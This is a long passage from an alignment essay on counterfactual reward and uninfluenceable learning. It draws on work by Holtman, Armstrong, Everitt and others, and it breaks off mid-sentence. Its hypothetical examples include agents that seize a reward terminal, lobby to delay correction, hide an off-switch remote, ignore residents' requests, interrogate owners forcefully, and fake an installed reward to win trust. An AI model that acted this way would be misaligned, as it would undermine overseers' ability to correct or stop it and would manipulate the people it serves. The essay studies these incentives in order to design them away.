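In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, Shpitser and Pearl (2012) work out which counterfactual questions experiments can answer. They use structural causal models, in which each observable variable is a function of other variables and unobserved background variables. To find what would have happened under a different action, we first use the evidence to update the probabilities of the background variables. We then set the action to its new value, keep every other function the same, and recalculate.

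This assumes that the same mechanisms and background variables operate in the real and imagined worlds. For the household robot, the background variables might include the owner's hunger and mood, and the mechanism is how these and the robot's behaviour lead to a choice. The robot's behaviour may change the choice, but not the mechanism. If owners decide in a completely different way when they think a robot is broken, the model has to include this, or data from working robots will be misleading.

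Experiments leave some questions open even when the mechanisms are stable. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of owners would choose tidying if left alone, and 50 per cent would if asked neutrally. A designer can estimate both figures by leaving some owners alone and asking others. If the default is to leave the owner alone, a robot that knows nothing else about its owner can put the probability that its owner would have chosen tidying at 0.7.

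Now suppose the robot has asked, and the owner has said "cooking". The robot needs to know what fraction of the people who give this answer would have chosen tidying if left alone. The earlier value of 0.4 relied on the assumption that questions only change people's minds from tidying to cooking. Other assumptions fit the same two figures.

| Assumption about owners | Probability that tidying is correct | Value of tidying | Value of cooking | Robot's choice |
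|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions never turn cooking into tidying | 0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | Cook |
| The two answers are independent | 0.7 | 4.2 | 2.4 | Tidy |
| All who say "cooking" when asked would have chosen tidying alone | 1 | 6 | 0 | Tidy |

The last row is far-fetched but consistent with the trial. In it, 20 per cent of owners always choose tidying, 50 per cent switch to cooking when asked, and 30 per cent switch the other way. From the trial figures alone, we can conclude only that the probability is between 0.4 and 1, which isn't enough to decide whether the robot should cook. A larger trial would not narrow this range.

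Shpitser and Pearl state the general rule that if two models agree on the results of every experiment but disagree about some quantity, no calculation from the experiments can recover that quantity. Their algorithm takes a counterfactual question and a diagram of which variables affect which. It either returns a formula in terms of experimental results or fails, and they prove that when it fails, no such formula exists for that diagram.

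Some counterfactuals do pass this test, including a few that seem impossible to work out. Suppose robots in ordinary use ask half of all owners, and 80 per cent of the owners they leave alone choose tidying. If a trial shows that 70 per cent of all owners would choose tidying when left alone, then 60 per cent of the owners the robots asked would have chosen it if left alone, because 0.8 and 0.6 average to 0.7. *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (2012) studies when quantities of this type can be computed from ordinary observations and a causal diagram, without an experiment. But the calculation above conditions only on the fact that a robot asked, and not on the owner's answer, which is the evidence most useful to our robot.

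To use that answer, the designer needs a further assumption. The one in the first row of the table is an example of monotonicity, which means that a change of action pushes everyone in the same direction or not at all. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) proposes a related condition for cases with more than two outcomes. Roughly, a different action could have changed the outcome only to one that it makes relatively more likely. With two outcomes, this condition is the same as the assumption in the first row. The condition is reasonable for many purposes, but the data don't imply it.

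Another option is to leave the same owner alone on Monday and ask them on Tuesday. This would provide the missing pairs of answers if the owner's hunger, mood and opinions were the same on both days, which is again an assumption. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) notes that counterfactual inference needs both the probabilities of each action's outcomes and the causal model behind them, and that people rarely know both. A world model could predict the owner perfectly in every situation the robot ever met and still be wrong about the counterfactual.

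### Finding the human in the model

The formula for the counterfactual reward doesn't include a human, although we have so far assumed that the world model contains an owner who chooses. The reward-learning process uses only the robot's actions and observations, so "the owner chooses tidying" has to mean something like "the microphone picks up the word 'tidying'". If a television would have said the word first under the default policy, the rule counts that as the owner's choice, and the result is wrong even though the robot can't rig it.

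Armstrong and colleagues relate this to the symbol grounding problem, the problem of connecting the symbols in a formal system to the things they stand for. One response is to define the choice in terms of the hidden state of the world instead of the microphone, but someone then has to decide which part of the model represents the owner's decision. Everitt and colleagues describe the counterfactual reward as a hidden variable outside the agent's influence, and warn that such variables are harder to specify than the reward function currently installed in the agent.

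In a learned model, that part may not have a stable location. In a different context, Everitt and colleagues describe two models that are both 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One encodes this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses these numbers directly would encourage opposite behaviour if the second model replaced the first, even though the world had not changed. A definition of "the owner chose tidying" that refers to part of a model could fail in the same way after further training.

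The world model might also have no part that represents what the human would have chosen. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations only encourages it to represent facts that some possible future observation would reveal. What the owner would have said yesterday if the robot had left them alone may never affect anything the robot sees. The late chance, separate facts and shared fact models all predict the robot's observations equally well, so training on prediction alone doesn't favor any of them.

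Defining "choose" is no easier than finding the human. An owner might nod while talking on the phone, or say "cooking, I suppose" to end the conversation. In the story of the ghost, the mother says "banker" in her own voice, but the opinion isn't hers. In a more ordinary case, a mother might read out a note that the father left. The designer has to decide whether that counts as her choice and express the decision using variables that the model contains.

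## Does the agent pursue a hypothetical reward or a real one?

Suppose the designer has settled what counts as a choice, and the child in the gridworld knows that its mother would have said "banker". It walks to the money without asking her, so she never makes the choice that determines its reward. The child seems to be pursuing a hypothetical reward, but that could mean two things. An agent might maximise a reward function that people would have chosen in an imagined situation, or its score for events that happen only in an imagined situation.

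A counterfactual reward is hypothetical only in that nobody actually made the choice that defines it. In the value formula, the default policy $\pi_0$ determines the reward function $R$, but $R$ then scores the history that the agent's real policy produces, so the child gets ten points for reaching the real money. Everitt and colleagues diagram this with two copies of most variables, one for what really happens and one for what the agent predicts would have happened under the default policy. Each reward depends on the real state and the imagined reward function. The imagined state matters only because it affects which reward function people would have installed.

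Someone who buys groceries for a friend they can't reach is in a similar position. The friend never wrote a list, so the shopper has to guess what would have been on it, but they still have to buy real food.

Because the agent acts on the real world, it can also do real harm if people would have chosen a bad reward function. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes owners who want an agent to maximise human happiness but can't define it, so they start with a reward function that counts smiling people. If they would have chosen this function under the default policy, the agent can't influence that choice, but it still has a reason to give real people drugs that make them smile, because their smiles increase its score.

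### Planning in an imagined world

Holtman's own designs use imagined outcomes. On every turn, the agent builds a "planning world" from what it has learnt about its surroundings, with some deliberate changes. It works out which action would be best there and performs that action in the real world. Holtman calls this counterfactual planning.

One of these agents makes paperclips and has an input terminal through which people can send it a better reward function. Its current function gives one point per paperclip. It can either make ten paperclips or use the terminal to give itself a function that gives $10^{10000}$ points a turn whatever happens. An agent that planned with an accurate model would take over the terminal, because it would lose only ten points now and gain far more on the next turn. Holtman points out that it would fight people for the terminal even if it had only a one per cent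 chance of winning.

To prevent this, Holtman changes the planning world so that the terminal's current signal determines the reward on all later turns. Installing the enormous function would have no effect in that world, so the agent makes paperclips. The real terminal still works, so if people send a new reward function through it, the agent builds its next planning world around that function and starts pursuing the new goal.

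| Agent | Reward function it uses | Outcomes it scores when planning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Whatever its learning process will really produce | Those it really expects |
| Agent with a counterfactual reward | What people would have chosen under the default policy | Those it really expects |
| Holtman's agent with a terminal | What the terminal specifies now | Those in a world where later signals have no effect |

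Holtman also designs an agent with a stop button that works in reality but not in the planning world. Holtman argues that we shouldn't expect the real agent to disable the button to get more reward, because only the imagined agent has that reward function. The real agent takes whatever action is best in the planning world, where pressing the button doesn't stop anything. We could give the real agent its own reward function, which gives one point whenever it follows this rule, but any behaviour at all would count as rational by that method. An agent with a counterfactual reward doesn't need this distinction, since it plans for the same world it acts in.

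An agent that plans in an altered world may choose a plan that doesn't suit the real one. The terminal does nothing in the planning world, and in some of Holtman's earlier simulations the imagined people physically attacked the agent because of this, which affected what the real agent did. The agent may also damage the terminal for reasons unrelated to its signal, since the terminal's metal still exists in the planning world and the agent could turn it into paperclips. Holtman suggests keeping the terminal far from the factory and supplying plenty of scrap metal nearby.

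### A change of mind that the default leaves out

Holtman's agent at least follows the instructions people actually send. An agent with a counterfactual reward treats them only as evidence and may ignore them. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn about this, as do Everitt and colleagues. How much it matters that the agent ignores an instruction depends on why people changed their minds.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent that runs a car factory for 25 turns and can build ten cars a turn. Its first reward function gives two points for a petrol car and one for an electric car. After the sixth turn, people who have become more worried about global warming send it a new function, which subtracts two points for each petrol car and still gives one for each electric car. The agent can postpone this update by building only nine petrol cars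 in a turn and spending the remaining resources on lobbying.

An agent that simply maximises the reward it will receive has a strong reason to lobby. Each turn of lobbying loses it one petrol car, worth two points, but each turn that the update is delayed gains it about ten. If its lobbying is effective enough, people never send the update. Holtman's agent, an earlier version of the one with the terminal, has a term in its reward that cancels any gain or loss from an update. It never lobbies, so it builds petrol cars for six turns and electric cars for the remaining 19.

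Now suppose the factory's agent instead has a counterfactual reward, its default policy is to leave the factory idle, and it can predict what people would choose. If a climate report that would have appeared anyway changes people's minds, it would also have changed them had the factory been idle. The agent foresees this and builds electric cars from the first turn, before anybody asks. Everitt and colleagues count this kind of anticipation as an advantage. Holtman's agent can't anticipate the change, because it plans as though its present reward function will last forever. Holtman lists a related risk that such an agent might dismantle equipment its present function doesn't need. Here, that could include the tools for making electric cars.

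But suppose the residents change their minds because the factory's cars have filled the town with smog. An idle factory wouldn't have caused smog, so the residents would have kept the first reward function. The agent therefore builds petrol cars for all 25 turns, even though the residents have asked it to stop. The table scores the whole run by the function the residents hold at the end.

| Why people change their minds | Cars built with a counterfactual reward | Score | Cars built by Holtman's agent | Score |
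|---|---|---|---|---|
| A climate report that would have appeared anyway | 250 electric | 250 | 60 petrol, 190 electric | 70 |
| Smog from the factory's own cars | 250 petrol | −500 | 60 petrol, 190 electric | 70 |

Suppose the agent is unsure, and let $p$ be the probability that people would have come to prefer electric cars if the factory had stayed idle. A petrol car then has an expected value of $2(1-p)-2p=2-4p$, and an electric car is always worth 1, so the agent builds electric cars if $p$ is greater than one quarter. A real request for electric cars can raise $p$ above one quarter if people's reasons for it would also have existed with the factory idle. If people mention only the smog, their request is much weaker evidence.

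The residents in this example have learnt something true about petrol cars from what the factory did, and they are neither confused nor manipulated. A counterfactual reward with an idle default excludes that lesson along with the effects of lobbying.

The agent that counts smiles has the same problem in a more worrying form. In Holtman's example, the owners see what the agent does, notice the loophole, and change the reward function to stop counting people on smile-inducing drugs. If the default is to do nothing, nobody in the imagined run takes the drugs, and the owners there may never discover the loophole. The agent's counterfactual reward would then keep counting drugged smiles after the real owners had excluded them. People are especially likely to miss this kind of mistake until they see an agent act on it.

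### When ignoring a request is right

A defender of the method can reply that an agent should sometimes ignore what people ask for. If the factory's lobbyists persuade the residents to demand more petrol cars, that demand is a poor guide to what the residents want. The same is true of an instruction that is forged or given under threat. Everitt and colleagues note that ignoring an update does no harm if the update is wrong.

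However, the agent discounts both a complaint about the factory's smog and a demand produced by lobbying, because neither would have arisen if the factory had been idle. Stratification had the same problem distinguishing legitimate learning from manipulation.

A designer can also choose a default policy that gives people more chances to speak, such as visiting the user on the board with rocks and diamonds. In the factory, the default could be to build ten petrol cars a turn, never lobby, and accept any new reward function. If the agent followed that default, smog would appear and the residents would object. The agent would predict this and build electric cars from the start, scoring 250 instead of −500.

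This result is better but strange. Because no smog ever appears in the real town, the residents never learn what is wrong with petrol cars. They may keep asking for the cars, but they don't control the factory, and the agent will keep refusing because of a complaint they would have made in other circumstances. They might be grateful if they understood the reason.

A default of building petrol cars also reveals only the faults of petrol cars. If the electric cars turn out to catch fire in people's garages, nobody in the imagined run complains, because the default policy never builds an electric car. The agent again has no reason to treat the real complaints as decisive. Any single default policy leaves most actions untried. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that uninfluenceable learning requires designers to sort out a great deal in advance, and here the designers would have to anticipate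 what people will learn from the agent's behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues suggest letting users replace the learning process. The agent would plan as though users would never do this, so it would have no reason to prevent the change. If it began to ignore important requests, users could abandon the counterfactual reward and switch the agent to a process that simply returns the implemented reward function. They would regain control because the agent would then obey their updates, though it would no longer anticipate them.

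### Control through events the agent can't influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose another construction, which they call a causal counterfactual, for cases where a real event has to control the agent. In their concert example, the manager might want the robot to serve drinks according to the actual wristbands, without giving it a reason to hand out extra ones.

Let $X$ be an event that the agent can influence. The designer wants the agent to pursue the reward function $R_1$ if $X$ happens and $R_0$ if it doesn't. If the reward switched between them depending on $X$, the agent would try to bring about whichever case gave more reward. The designer therefore looks for two auxiliary events, $Y_1$ and $Y_0$, whose probabilities don't depend on the agent's policy.

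These events have to be tied to $X$. Write $I_{Y_1}(h)$ for the probability of $Y_1$ given the history $h$, and $I_X^\pi(h)$ for the probability of $X$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there. After every history, the auxiliary events must satisfy

$$I_{Y_1}(h)\le \min_\pi I_X^\pi(h),\qquad I_{Y_0}(h)\le \min_\pi\bigl(1-I_X^\pi(h)\bigr).$$

The probability of $Y_1$ can therefore never exceed the lowest probability of $X$ that the agent could bring about, and $Y_0$ has the same relation to $X$ not happening. At least one of the two events must also remain possible after every history, and each must be statistically independent of the reward function it goes with. The agent's reward is then

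$$R=I_{Y_0}R_0+I_{Y_1}R_1.$$

Once $X$ is certain, the inequality for $Y_0$ forces the probability of $Y_0$ to zero, so only $I_{Y_1}R_1$ is left. The agent can't change the probability of $Y_1$, and $Y_1$ is independent of $R_1$, so the expected reward is the expected value of $R_1$ times a fixed positive number. The best policy for this reward is therefore the best policy for $R_1$. By the same argument, the agent pursues $R_0$ once it is certain that $X$ won't happen.

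For the concert, Armstrong and O'Rourke build the auxiliary events from the random checks in which a human corrects wrong wristbands. One event is that a human has checked a guest who is an adult, and the other is that a human has checked a guest who is a minor. After a check, an adult always has a wristband and a minor never does, whatever the robot decided at the door. The robot can't influence a guest's age or the random selection. It gains a point for serving a checked adult, loses a point for serving a checked minor, and gets nothing for serving anybody else.

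The robot often doesn't know whether a human has checked a guest, so it relies on probabilities. Suppose it gave a wristband to a guest who looked old enough, and the guest is still wearing it at the bar. The probability that the guest is an adult whom a human has checked is 2/299, or about 0.7 per cent. The guest can't be a minor whom a human has checked, because the human would have taken the wristband away. Serving the guest therefore has a small positive expected reward, so the robot serves them. A guest without a wristband might be a checked minor but can't be a checked adult, so the robot refuses to serve them.

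Handing out more wristbands no longer earns the robot anything. Half of the guests are adults and a human checks one guest in a hundred, so one guest in 200 is a checked adult. That guest reaches the bar with a wristband even if the robot refused to give them one. The expected drinks reward is therefore 1/200 of a point per guest, whatever the robot does. Only the penalties at the door affect whom it gives wristbands to, so it judges by appearance.

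The causal counterfactual differs from the earlier method when the robot mistakenly gives a wristband to someone who looks too young. With a default of always asking for identification, the robot thinks there is only about a one in three chance that the guest is an adult, so it refuses to serve them. With the causal counterfactual, it serves them, because a minor checked by a human would not have a wristband. The guest is probably a minor, so this may be worse for the venue, but the real wristband determines what the robot does.

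The main difficulty is finding suitable events. If the manager also took wristbands away from drunk adults, an adult whom a human had checked might no longer have one. The inequality would fail, and the designer would need another pair of events. Finding an event is even harder for a household robot, because the event must guarantee that the owner will ask for cooking, and nothing the robot says can change the event's probability.

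The drinks reward also becomes very small. If the robot lost one hundredth of a point for pouring a drink, it would stop serving, since the penalty would exceed the expected reward of 2/299. Multiplying the drinks reward by a hundred would fix this without giving the robot a reason to hand out extra wristbands.

This construction doesn't require the robot to imagine a different policy. It acts at the bar as though a human had checked every guest, because it earns nothing for serving the others. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a general version of this effect, which they call "effective disbelief". Suppose an agent gets a constant reward $c$ if an event $Z$ happens and the reward $R$ otherwise, and it can't influence the probability of $Z$. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

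$$c\,P(Z)+P(\text{not }Z)\,V_{\text{not }Z}(R,\pi),$$

where $V_{\text{not }Z}(R,\pi)$ is the reward the policy would earn on average if $Z$ were impossible. Only this term depends on the policy. The agent therefore behaves as though $Z$ can't happen, even if it knows that $Z$ almost certainly will.

### An oracle that learns when nobody reads its answer

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. People act on its answers, so it can choose an answer for its effects instead of its accuracy. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume, as a precaution, that some answer would persuade people to release the oracle and that it would want to be released. Their "counterfactual oracle" design gives it no reason to produce that answer.

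People ask the oracle to predict some quantity $F$, such as a share price in three months' time. After it answers, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the true value of $F$ and scores the prediction. If no erasure happens, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. For a prediction $o$, a suitable reward is

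$$R=-I_E\,(F-o)^2,$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The best prediction is the average value of $F$ in cases where nobody reads the answer. A hidden answer can't affect $F$, provided the automatic system is secure, so the oracle can't improve its score by influencing people.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* includes an experiment with 26 fictional companies, whose profits range from 0 to 25 if nobody reads the oracle's predictions. If a prediction is public, investors and customers react to it, and the company's profit becomes 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the company makes $4.2+3.6=7.8$. The oracle, a small neural network, learnt to predict profits using only the episodes in which nobody saw its answer. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in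 the public ones.

People who use this oracle give up some accuracy in its public predictions. Once the network has learnt perfectly, every public prediction is too low by 30 per cent of the company's undisturbed profit. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the average squared error is about 19. An oracle that earned its reward from public predictions could be exactly right about the company in the example by predicting 10.5, because the profit would then be $4.2+6.3=10.5$. But its prediction would help cause that profit, and the design removes the incentive to make such self-fulfilling predictions.

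*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this oracle with a two-world diagram, like the one for a counterfactual reward. But the oracle's reward depends only on the outcome in the world where nobody reads its answer, so it has no incentive to change the outcome in the actual world. An agent with a counterfactual reward, by contrast, still gets its score from the actual world.

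For the oracle, the hypothetical case sometimes really happens. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that the design amounts to supervised learning in which the system keeps learning from correct answers while it is in use, but only on randomly chosen episodes. *problems with counterfactual oracles* similarly separates "training" episodes from "use" episodes, in which people read the answer but the system does not learn. Because erasures are random, the hidden episodes are a fair sample of the questions people ask. The oracle can learn the average it needs from these episodes, without the untestable assumptions about individual people that a household robot may need.

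The oracle gets no training signal from the public episodes, which are the majority, and people don't get its answer when an erasure happens. They can also ask only questions whose answers an automatic system can score. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test the treatment after an erasure, even though nobody has seen the oracle's advice.

They also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could predict this and what would happen after people read the second one's answer. The first oracle's answer would then describe a world influenced by an oracle, which the erasure was supposed to prevent.

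Random erasure works because the oracle gives the same answer whether or not anybody will read it, so the hidden episodes test the same action that people rely on in the others. A default policy, by contrast, replaces the agent's actions. A household robot could follow its default on a few random days and record what its owner chose, but those days wouldn't test what the robot would otherwise have done. On the remaining days, it would still have to infer what the owner would have chosen under the default.

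## What can the agent still gain by influencing people?

A household robot with a counterfactual reward can't change what its owner would have chosen under the default policy. But it still shares a house with the real owner, who answers its questions, gets in its way and can switch it off. Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out which reasons an agent like this still has to influence people.

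### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as shapes joined by arrows. Squares stand for the agent's actions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else, such as the state of the world on each turn. A solid arrow from one shape to another means the first may affect the second. A dotted arrow into an action means the agent knows the value at the arrow's start when it acts.

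An agent has an instrumental goal of bringing something about if it can do so and would get more reward as a result. This is possible only if the diagram contains a path that follows the arrows from one of the agent's actions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a path isn't enough to show that the agent has the goal, because an arrow only means that one thing may affect another. For example, if the implemented reward function already gives the highest possible reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it, even though the path exists.

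Sometimes a variable can affect the rewards only through the agent's own later actions. The variable then matters only for what the agent can learn from it, so the only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, changing a weather forecast doesn't change whether it rains, but making the forecast more accurate would help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

In the diagram of a standard agent, a path runs from its actions through the implemented reward function to the reward. For an agent with a counterfactual reward, Everitt and colleagues use a twin network, a diagram with two copies of the world. The reward depends on the state in the first copy, where the agent follows its actual policy, and on the reward function in the second, where it follows the default policy. No arrow leads from the agent's actions in the first copy into the second.

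The real implemented reward function still appears in the first copy, with a dotted arrow to the agent's next action. The agent can read this function and treat it as evidence of what users would have installed under the default. Every path from it to a reward therefore passes through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under three assumptions, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about its counterfactual counterpart.

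### What an answer is worth

As an example of this incentive, suppose the household robot's default is to leave the owner alone, and the owner would then choose this evening between tidying and cooking. The robot has to start work this morning. As before, a tidy house is worth 6 if tidying is correct, a meal is worth 8 if cooking is correct, and an owner left alone would choose tidying with probability 0.7. Asking people a question can change their answer from tidying to cooking, but not from cooking to tidying.

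| What the robot does first | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Says nothing | 4.2 |
| Presses the owner to say "cooking" | 4.2 |
| Asks once, neutrally | 5.4 |
| Questions the owner until it knows what they would have chosen alone | 6.6 |

If the robot says nothing, it tidies and expects 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. If it presses the owner, the owner answers "cooking" 80 per cent of the time, but five eighths of the owners who give that answer would have chosen tidying if left alone. The robot therefore still tidies, and the pressure gains it nothing. A robot that took the owner's answer as final would press, because pressing would score 7.6 on average, compared with 7 for a neutral question.

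The neutral question helps because its answer gives the robot better evidence. Half the time the owner says "tidying", and the robot can be certain that tidying is right. Otherwise the robot cooks, with a 0.6 chance of being right. Interrogating the owner, shown in the last row, is worth a further 1.2 points, so the robot will do it unless doing so loses it more than that.

Everitt and colleagues give forceful interrogation as an example of this problem. They also note that an agent that can't affect which reward function it infers may still use undesirable means to infer it sooner. For example, if every hour of work is worth a point, the robot has a reason to phone its owner during a funeral to find out sooner what work the owner wants done.

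The owner's reward function might prevent this. If the owner would have chosen one that subtracts five points for each interrogation, the robot would ask politely or not at all. But an owner whom the robot has always left alone may never think to add such a penalty.

### When the assumptions fail

The first assumption is that the implemented reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues note that the assumption fails if an agent can change its function to convince others that it will cooperate. For example, a neighbour might lend a vacuum cleaner only to robots whose installed function rewards returning it. A counterfactual agent could install that function, borrow the vacuum cleaner, and continue to pursue its original reward.

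The second assumption is that rewards are state-based, meaning they depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent currently has installed. This would fail if the owner would have chosen a function that gives a point for every day the robot is set to "tidying". The robot could then gain points by switching itself to "tidying" and keeping the owner away from the setting.

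The third assumption is that the implemented reward function contains no information about how the world works. But people's corrections can contain a lot of it. For example, a robot could test whether anyone is at home by changing its own setting and seeing whether somebody corrects it. It would then be influencing the reward function to learn something unrelated to what its owner wants.

Privacy is plausible for a program on a well-protected computer, but much less plausible for a person's opinions. An owner who comes to prefer cooking may buy ingredients, clear the kitchen and invite guests. These actions affect how easily the robot can earn its reward, so the robot may have a reason to change the owner's mind even though doing so doesn't change its reward function.

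### The owner is part of the world

The off switch is a more serious example. Suppose the robot knows that tidying is correct, but there is an even chance that its owner will switch it off before it finishes. Hiding the remote control would take time and reduce its score by one point. The robot's expected score is 3 points if it leaves the remote alone and 5 if it hides it.

The counterfactual reward doesn't remove this incentive. In the twin network, the robot's action affects the owner's use of the switch, which affects the state of the house and then the reward, all within the first copy of the world. The default policy protects only the choice of reward function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the general point that an agent has a reason to modify any human enforcement process that stands between it and its goal.

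A penalty of more than two points for interfering with the switch would stop this robot, but only if the owner would have included one under the default, when the robot is inactive and nobody has a reason to think about off switches.

Shortening the agent's planning horizon weakens its incentive to influence people. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to consider only its current step, with an overseer's approval added to the immediate reward. By the same rule about paths, this agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, so it has no reason to prevent a later shutdown. It may still have a reason to influence the overseer's approval of the current step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adds that some influence increases reward immediately, as when a recommender system shows clickbait that gets a click now but disappoints the user later. A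 longer horizon would discourage the clickbait, since disappointed users give lower rewards later.

An agent may also change what people want in the course of satisfying what they would have wanted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives for an AI whose users' preferences change. One of them, "natural shifts reward", scores each moment by the preferences the person would have had at that moment if the AI had done nothing:

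$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, $R_\theta$ is the reward function for that state, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. This is close to Everitt and colleagues' version of a counterfactual reward with an inactive default, in which the reward function can also differ from one turn to the next.

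The objective works well for Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video −100, but it changes his mind, and he rates each later one +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Under the natural shifts reward, every conspiracy video counts as −100 because Bob would never have become a conspiracy theorist on his own, so the AI does not convert him.

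This way of defining reward works badly for Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he would keep the ambition but never act on it. The AI can persuade him to become a poet, but he will then hate the life and rate it −10 at every step. Since the AI scores his life by the ambition he would have kept if left alone, it pushes him to become a poet and remain one.

This is consistent with Everitt and colleagues' claim. The AI aims to make Derek a poet, and becoming one changes his preferences. The AI doesn't change them in order to get a better reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines an incentive more broadly, to cover every case where all the best policies change how people's preferences develop. The broader definition seems more useful for Derek's case, since he ends up miserable whether or not the AI intended to change his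 preferences.

### Extending the default to other parts of the world

A designer can also apply the method to things other than the reward function. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. When planning, their agent assumes that the delicate part will develop as it would under a default, whatever the agent does. They treat the counterfactual reward as a special case in which the delicate part is the reward function.

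In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path is worth 1 and taking the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Their agent plans as though the person will stay put, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

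A designer could treat the off switch the same way. If the robot planned as though it had an even chance of being shut down whether or not it hid the remote control, hiding the remote would lower its expected score from 3 to 2.

Removing the incentive to cause a change doesn't prevent the change. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They tested this in a simulation where small neural networks recommended articles to users and earned a reward for each click. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever they saw.

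Farquhar and colleagues periodically replaced the worst-scoring recommenders with copies of the best, and based the scores on the preferences users would have had if they had received random recommendations. Users' preferences then changed more slowly than with ordinary scoring, and the recommendations remained about as accurate. The preferences still changed, though. Even random recommendations had some effect on them, and accurate ones had more because they showed people the same topics more often.

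Another approach is to penalize an agent for changing users' preferences at all. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that this would give the agent a reason to stop users from developing new interests of their own. An agent that plans with imagined preferences has no reason to do this, but it also has no reason to prevent an echo chamber its recommendations accidentally create.

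### What other designs leave the agent to gain

The main alternatives to a default policy also score what happens in the real world, but with different reward functions. In the table, $\Theta_t$ is the function installed on turn $t$, $\Theta_k$ is the one installed when the agent makes its plan, $\Theta_*$ is the one the user really intends, and $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the one users would have installed by turn $t$ under the default.

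| Design | Scores turn $t$ by | Remaining incentive towards the reward function or feedback | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | $\Theta_t$ | Get a function that is easier to satisfy | Nothing extra |
| Current function, expecting changes | $\Theta_k$ | Keep the present function | All three assumptions |
| Current function, ignoring changes | $\Theta_k$ | None | Private and state-based functions |
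| Direct learning | $\Theta_*$ | Make feedback more informative about what the user intends | Similar assumptions about feedback, and a model of how it relates to intentions |
| Default policy | $\tilde\Theta_t$ | Make the installed function more informative about the counterfactual one | All three assumptions, a default and a causal world model |
| Algebraic correction | The learnt function plus a correction | Influence the result in ways that leave its average unchanged | A default and ordinary predictions |

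Everitt and colleagues trace planning with the current reward function to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent always judges possible futures by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by replacing that function with one that is easier to satisfy.

If the agent expects its reward function to change, though, it has a reason to prevent the change, which is why one agent on the board with rocks and diamonds stayed away from the user. That incentive is a drawback if users want to correct the agent, but it also encourages the agent to protect its reward function from accidents.

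The other variant plans as if it will always follow its current reward function, even though that function may change. Under the first two assumptions, it has no instrumental goal for the reward function, not even to learn more about it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this result is stronger than the one for a default policy.

The disadvantage of this variant is that, like Holtman's agent in the car factory, it doesn't prepare for new instructions.

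### Learning what the user really intends

A direct learner tries to maximise the reward function the user really intends, and treats everything the user says or does as evidence about it. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at first, and the machine learns about it from the person's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues show that the machine's only instrumental goal for the person's feedback is to make it more informative about the shared goal, so forceful interrogation is a problem here too.

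A direct learner needs a rule for how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible intention. It never observes the intention, so it can't learn this rule from its data, and the designer has to supply it. Designers often assume that people pick the option that best serves their goal, with occasional mistakes. This assumption may be wrong when the agent has tampered with the feedback. Suppose a robot starts with even odds that its owner wants it to cook, and its rule assumes that owners state their real preference nine times out of ten. If it hears "cooking", it becomes 90 per cent confident that the owner wants cooking. But if it had worn the owner down until they would have said "cooking" whatever they wanted, it should have stayed at 50 per cent.

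The default-policy method has an advantage here because it needs to predict only which reward function people would install under the default, and a machine can observe an installed reward function, unlike an intention. (The algorithm Everitt and colleagues outline does guess the user's intention, but only as a step towards this prediction.) The agent can learn to make the prediction if people choose in the same stable way in the real and imagined worlds, although the trials with household owners showed that this may still leave gaps.

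The agent's reward is whatever people would have chosen under the default policy, including their mistakes. If they would have installed a reward function that counts smiles, the agent is rewarded for smiles. A direct learner with a good model of human error might work out that they meant to reward happiness.

### Correcting the reward with algebra

Armstrong and colleagues also give a way to make a riggable process unriggable by changing its results. After each action $a$, they add a correction to the reward function that the process would otherwise produce:

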